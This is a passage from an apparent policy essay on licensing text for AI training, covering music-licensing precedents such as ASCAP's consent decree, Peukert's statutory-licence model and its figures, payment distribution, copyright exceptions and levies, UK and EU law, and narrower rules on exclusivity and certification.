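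This saves many contracts, but it also makes rival sellers act as one. The three newspaper archives in the earlier example could collect at most 37.5 when they sold separately, and up to 87.5 together. The US Department of Justice sued ASCAP and its rival BMI under antitrust law, and in 1941 both accepted consent decrees, which are court orders that the two sides agree on.

ASCAP's decree, as later amended, forbids it to take exclusive rights, so songwriters can still sell licences directly. ASCAP must license anyone who applies and treat similar customers alike. If ASCAP and a customer can't agree on a fee, a federal court in New York, known as the rate court, sets a reasonable one. The customer may play the music in the meantime, so it can wait for a ruling, which strengthens its bargaining position. In 2014 the rate court set the internet radio service Pandora's rate at 1.85% of revenue,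 after ASCAP had asked for up to 3%. On $100 million of annual revenue, the difference between 1.85% and 3% is $1.15 million a year.

The decrees bind only ASCAP and BMI. Global Music Rights, which a music manager founded in 2013, represents a short list of famous songwriters and is under no decree, so many radio stations now need its licence as well. A regulated collective for text could likewise lose its most sought-after members to an unregulated rival. The Internet Licensing Collective, whose first customer is Yahoo, is under no decree, but it has little market power for one to restrain while its largest members sell licences separately.

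### A fee set by a regulator

Peukert would not let copyright owners opt out. He proposes that a public authority or collecting society give each developer a blanket licence to train on copyrighted web pages. A rate-setting body, like the Copyright Royalty Board that sets some American music fees, would review the price as evidence emerged about what different kinds of text add to models. Large developers would pay more than small ones. In December 2025 an Indian government committee proposed a similar mandatory licence, with royalties tied to developers' revenue.

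The economic argument is in a study for the European Parliament, where Peukert (2025), in *The economics of copyright and AI*, separates the stock of existing works from the flow of new ones. Paying for works that already exist can't produce more of them, so for him the reason to pay is to keep people creating. In his model, the value of AI to its users is proportional to

s^γ × f^m

where s is the share of existing works that developers may use, and f is the number of new works as a share of the number needed to replace outdated ones, up to a maximum of 1. The exponents γ and m measure how much missing works and stale works hurt.

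Suppose γ is 1.5 and m is 0.5, and writers who aren't paid produce only 80% of the new works needed. Under a plain exception, developers may use everything that exists, so AI keeps 0.8^0.5, or 89%, of its potential value. If owners of a tenth of existing works opt out, it keeps 0.9^1.5 × 0.8^0.5, or 76%. Under a statutory licence that restores the lost writing, AI keeps its full potential value, minus what users lose through higher prices.

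Using parameters partly taken from research and partly assumed, Peukert estimates the total yearly benefit at $98.8 billion under a statutory licence, $84.6 billion under private licensing with equal bargaining power, $79.8 billion under an exception and $73.9 billion under an exception with opt-out. The amounts creators keep differ far more. Under private licensing, they keep about $32 billion a year after the cost of the additional work. Under the statutory licence, they receive $2.2 billion and spend nearly all of it on new work, which leaves them $3 million. Users are $42 billion better off under the statutory licence than under private licensing.

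These figures help explain why, according to Complete Music Update (2025), neither AI companies nor copyright owners are asking for a statutory licence. Owners would lose their rent, and developers would rather pay nothing.

Peukert presents the figures as illustrations, not policy advice, and some of the assumptions behind them favour the statutory licence. Users end up with $96.7 billion and AI companies with $2.3 billion, which requires nearly perfect competition. A monopolist serving the same customers would earn twice as much as the customers kept. Peukert finds that a fee does more harm in a concentrated market, because it adds to prices that are already too high, so he wants strong antitrust enforcement alongside it. The chatbot market is concentrated today. The $2.2 billion in royalties is also nearly half of the AI companies' sales in the simulation, which does not fit the "modest"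 royalty he recommends, although real sales have since grown far beyond those in the model.

The evidence that unpaid creators stop creating comes mainly from images. Peukert cites four studies of stock-photo platforms, which found that contributions fell by about 20% after the platforms allowed AI training, AI tools or AI images. Photographers may have left because AI images were crowding out theirs, in which case a training fee wouldn't necessarily bring them back. Newspaper reporters also depend more on their employer's budget than on the royalties they expect to earn.

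A regulator could easily set the wrong fee. Peukert advises erring on the high side, arguing that a fee slightly too high does little damage because it mostly moves money from users to creators, while one slightly too low deprives every user of some new work. Publishers would also press for a high fee, and each dollar above the cost of new work would again be rent.

Even with a well-chosen fee, a statutory licence would give developers only permission to copy. A start-up with a licence would still have to pay for access to the weekly's school-board story if the story sat behind a login or a network firm blocked the start-up's crawler. Unless the licence also covered grounding, private contracts would still determine who can use this week's news.

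### Who would get paid, and who would get sued

ASCAP can pay its members by use because it knows roughly which songs people heard. Sag objects that nobody can do this for training, because current technology can't trace which works shaped a model's answer, or by how much. A collecting body for text would have to divide its income equally among everyone who had ever posted anything. ASCAP sends no cheque below $100 and no bank transfer below $1, and most people's shares would be too small to send. Sag expects that the money would reach only the large owners who already have deals.

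Rough arithmetic supports half of this. If the $2.2 billion in Peukert's simulation were spread evenly over 15 trillion tokens, each token would earn about 0.015 cents a year. Someone whose 100 Reddit comments came to 5,000 tokens would earn 73 cents, below ASCAP's minimum. But a weekly with 50,000 stories of 1,000 tokens each would earn about $7,300, far more than the $500 licence, which nobody has offered it. The *New York Times* archive, at about 1/1,800 of the total, would earn $1.2 million, compared with the $20 million or more that Amazon pays. An equal split would leave out most individuals, as Sag says, but it would pay small publishers much more than private deals do.

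Paying by volume has a different fault, because a site with 50,000 invented stories would earn as much as the weekly, and anyone with a chatbot could make such a site in an afternoon. The collecting body would have to find out which text was genuine before paying for it, which would give certifiers a new customer. Peukert accepts that nobody can track individual works through training and suggests using data on groups of works to divide the money instead. He also hopes that signed records of origin will cut the cost of distributing payments, although whoever signs a record may not have written the text.

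Sag's objection is much weaker for grounding, because the system that fetches a page can record that it did so. A collecting body could therefore pay the weekly whenever an assistant used its story, if developers handed over honest records.

Jing's warning that a collective could cheaply sue small developers is about how fees are collected. Music licensing offers some evidence for it. ASCAP regularly sues bars and restaurants that play its songs without a licence, and in 1998 Congress exempted many small ones that only play the radio or television from needing one.

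How much this matters depends on what a start-up owes. Under a voluntary licence, the collective can refuse to sell, and a start-up that trains anyway risks damages for every work it copied. Under a statutory licence at, say, 2% of revenue, a start-up earning $1 million owes $20,000, and if it doesn't pay, the collective can sue only for that amount. Requiring the collective to license everyone, as ASCAP must, would protect small developers almost as well, and a minimum revenue threshold for payment would exempt the smallest.

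### Free copying and public collections

A copyright exception gives a start-up the most immediate help, because the company can train on open pages without paying for licences or hiring lawyers. Peukert cites research showing that countries with exceptions for automated text analysis have about 0.5% faster growth in research papers, patents and new companies. Those countries may also differ in ways that the researchers couldn't measure.

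In *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief that Meta paid for, Biga (2026) expects the largest economic gains from an exception without limits but regards the EU's opt-out as a balanced compromise. He points out that owners could still sue when a model's output copies their work. That protects a novelist whose chapters a chatbot repeats but does little for the weekly, since a chatbot can report the school closing in its own words.

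A copyright exception would remove the fee for permission to copy text but not the fee for access, which is mostly what Reddit charges for. Owners would have more reason to put text behind logins, and network firms that can recognize crawlers would gain power. Small developers could then be unable to reach pages that they had a right to copy.

Peukert ranks an exception with opt-out last because he assumes that owners who opt out withdraw their text and earn nothing. But some owners opt out in order to sell licences, as the British government argued when it still favoured such a system, according to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *AI, copyright and the creative industries* (2026). If large publishers opted out and signed licences, developers would lose less text than Peukert's model implies. The weekly would still have to choose between giving its text away and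 leaving it out.

Governments can avoid this choice by paying for text once and letting everyone use it. If the school-board story costs $300 and a public fund pays the reporter, a sixth developer or a university student can use it at no extra cost. Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026) proposes a levy to finance a fund for open information, but individual authors would have no right to claim a share. The French developer Mistral has called for a European content levy, according to Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026), which proposes its own collective payment scheme. A levy would help Mistral because its larger competitors would have to pay too, and it would not have to negotiate licences one by one.

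Existing open collections contain very little journalism, so developers can't rely only on text that is already free. Britain's Creative Content Exchange will test ways of licensing the digitised collections of the National Archives, the Science Museum Group and Historic England, which would make public bodies sellers of text. A fund that bought new reporting would fill more of the gap in journalism, but whoever ran it would decide which newspapers to support. A government that disliked a newspaper's coverage could stop paying for it, so the fund would need the same independence from ministers as a good public broadcaster.

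### Where British and EU law stands

In March 2026, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Peukert's. It wants Britain to keep copyright as it is, rule out a new exception with an opt-out, and require developers to disclose what they train on, so that copyright owners can bargain. Its main argument is that developers won't pay for what the law lets them take. It also notes that the creative industries added £124 billion to the economy in 2023, compared with about £12 billion from the AI sector in 2024. Because these figures measure the size of the two sectors, they are little help in estimating how much either would gain or lose if the law changed.

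The committee's better evidence is about what developers already buy. A Google witness said the company doesn't think it should license text that is free on the open web, but sees a market for archives, specialized datasets and text whose owners have opted out. The committee concluded that a broad exception would only make developers' current practice official. But the industry group techUK told the committee that smaller developers can't meet the demands of large content owners, and the Startup Coalition reported that some small owners refuse to license to start-ups because they are waiting for a bigger buyer. Developers also train most large models outside Britain, where its copyright law doesn't apply.

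The committee therefore looks to collective bodies and to specialized British models, which need less text. The Copyright Licensing Agency, which sells licences for British authors and publishers, told it that a licence for AI training and grounding was coming. The committee also suggests a payment right that writers couldn't sign away to their publishers. Without such a right, a fee paid to the copyright owner might not reach the writer, whether under a private deal or a blanket licence.

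The Lords' findings and the Parliament study, which Radsch's Brookings commentary calls strikingly similar, agree that private deals leave out most owners. But the Lords would protect an owner's right to refuse, while Peukert would abolish it. Radsch prefers a statutory licence that publishers can leave to make their own deals. The regulated fee would then become a minimum, because a publisher would leave only for a better deal. Famous publishers would keep much of their rent, and the weekly would at least be paid.

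The British government dropped its preference for a copyright exception with opt-out in March 2026, after a consultation that drew 11,520 responses, according to the Museums Association's *Government drops plans to introduce copyright exception for AI training* (2026). In May it said that it had no current plans to amend copyright law, as Berry Smith's *Report on AI, Copyright, and the Creative Industries* explains. *A masterclass in can-kicking*, by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, argues that commercial training in Britain therefore still requires a licence.

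Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive already provides an exception with opt-out. The Global Legal Post's *‘Blistering’ EU report calls for copyright reform* describes an earlier Parliament study that criticized developers' reliance on Article 4, because legislators didn't design it for generative AI, and proposed a compulsory payment scheme. In March 2026 the Parliament voted for what Euronews' *EU Parliament votes for ‘permanent’ fix for AI copyright* (2026) calls a permanent solution, but only the European Commission can propose legislation. The Commission consulted on possible measures until 3 November, according to The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026).

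On the day the consultation closed, an adviser to the EU's highest court gave a non-binding opinion in *Like Company*, a Hungarian publisher's case against Google. The case is the first on generative AI and copyright to reach that court, according to the Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Reflections on AG Szpunar’s Opinion in Like Company* (2026).

### Narrower rules

Legislators could also allow private deals but restrict some of their terms, most simply by banning exclusive licences. In the earlier case of two rival developers, the owner of an archive could earn 100 from one buyer or a total of 80 from two. A ban would cost the owner 20, let the second developer use the archive and give users a choice. But if the archive cost 90 a year to write, the owner would stop writing it. A ban therefore suits old archives and text that owners would produce anyway better than work that a developer commissions.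 It would also change little at first, because exclusive licences for text seem to be rare. Jing thinks existing antitrust law can deal with the harmful ones.

A rule giving all buyers equal terms would help start-ups only if it required the same formula, such as the same percentage of revenue, rather than the same sum. It would also have to override clauses that promise the first buyer the lowest price.

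Radsch wants developers and publishers to disclose the terms of their deals. A small publisher could then see what others earn, and a rate court could compare prices. But publishing prices can help sellers keep them high. In 1993 Denmark's competition authority began to publish what ready-mixed concrete firms charged, hoping to make them compete, and prices rose by 15% to 20% within a year. Each firm could see at once when a rival gave a discount. Because there are so few large developers, disclosure could also help them keep licence fees low. Filing the contracts confidentially with a regulator would give rate-setters the evidence without informing competitors.

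Local outlets could gain more if developers who license news had to include some of them. Radsch compares such a rule with the duty of cable companies to carry local channels. She also points to Australia and Canada, where laws push large platforms to bargain with publishers. In Canada, Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year, but Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram. A developer could similarly respond to a costly duty by licensing no news.

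Finally, a law could bar companies from both certifying and selling text. A marketplace that also issued certificates would have a reason to pass its own catalogue and fail a rival's. For a similar reason, a 2002 US law passed after the Enron scandal barred accounting firms from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. Certifiers of text barely exist yet, so the rule would be easier to adopt now than after firms have built businesses that combine the two roles.

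Separation raises total fees, though, because independent gatekeepers each charge their own. In the earlier example, three of them charged 75 in total, while a single firm would have charged 50. A milder rule would let one firm do both jobs if it tested rivals' text by the same published criteria and at the same fee as its own, and let an outside inspector repeat a sample of its tests.
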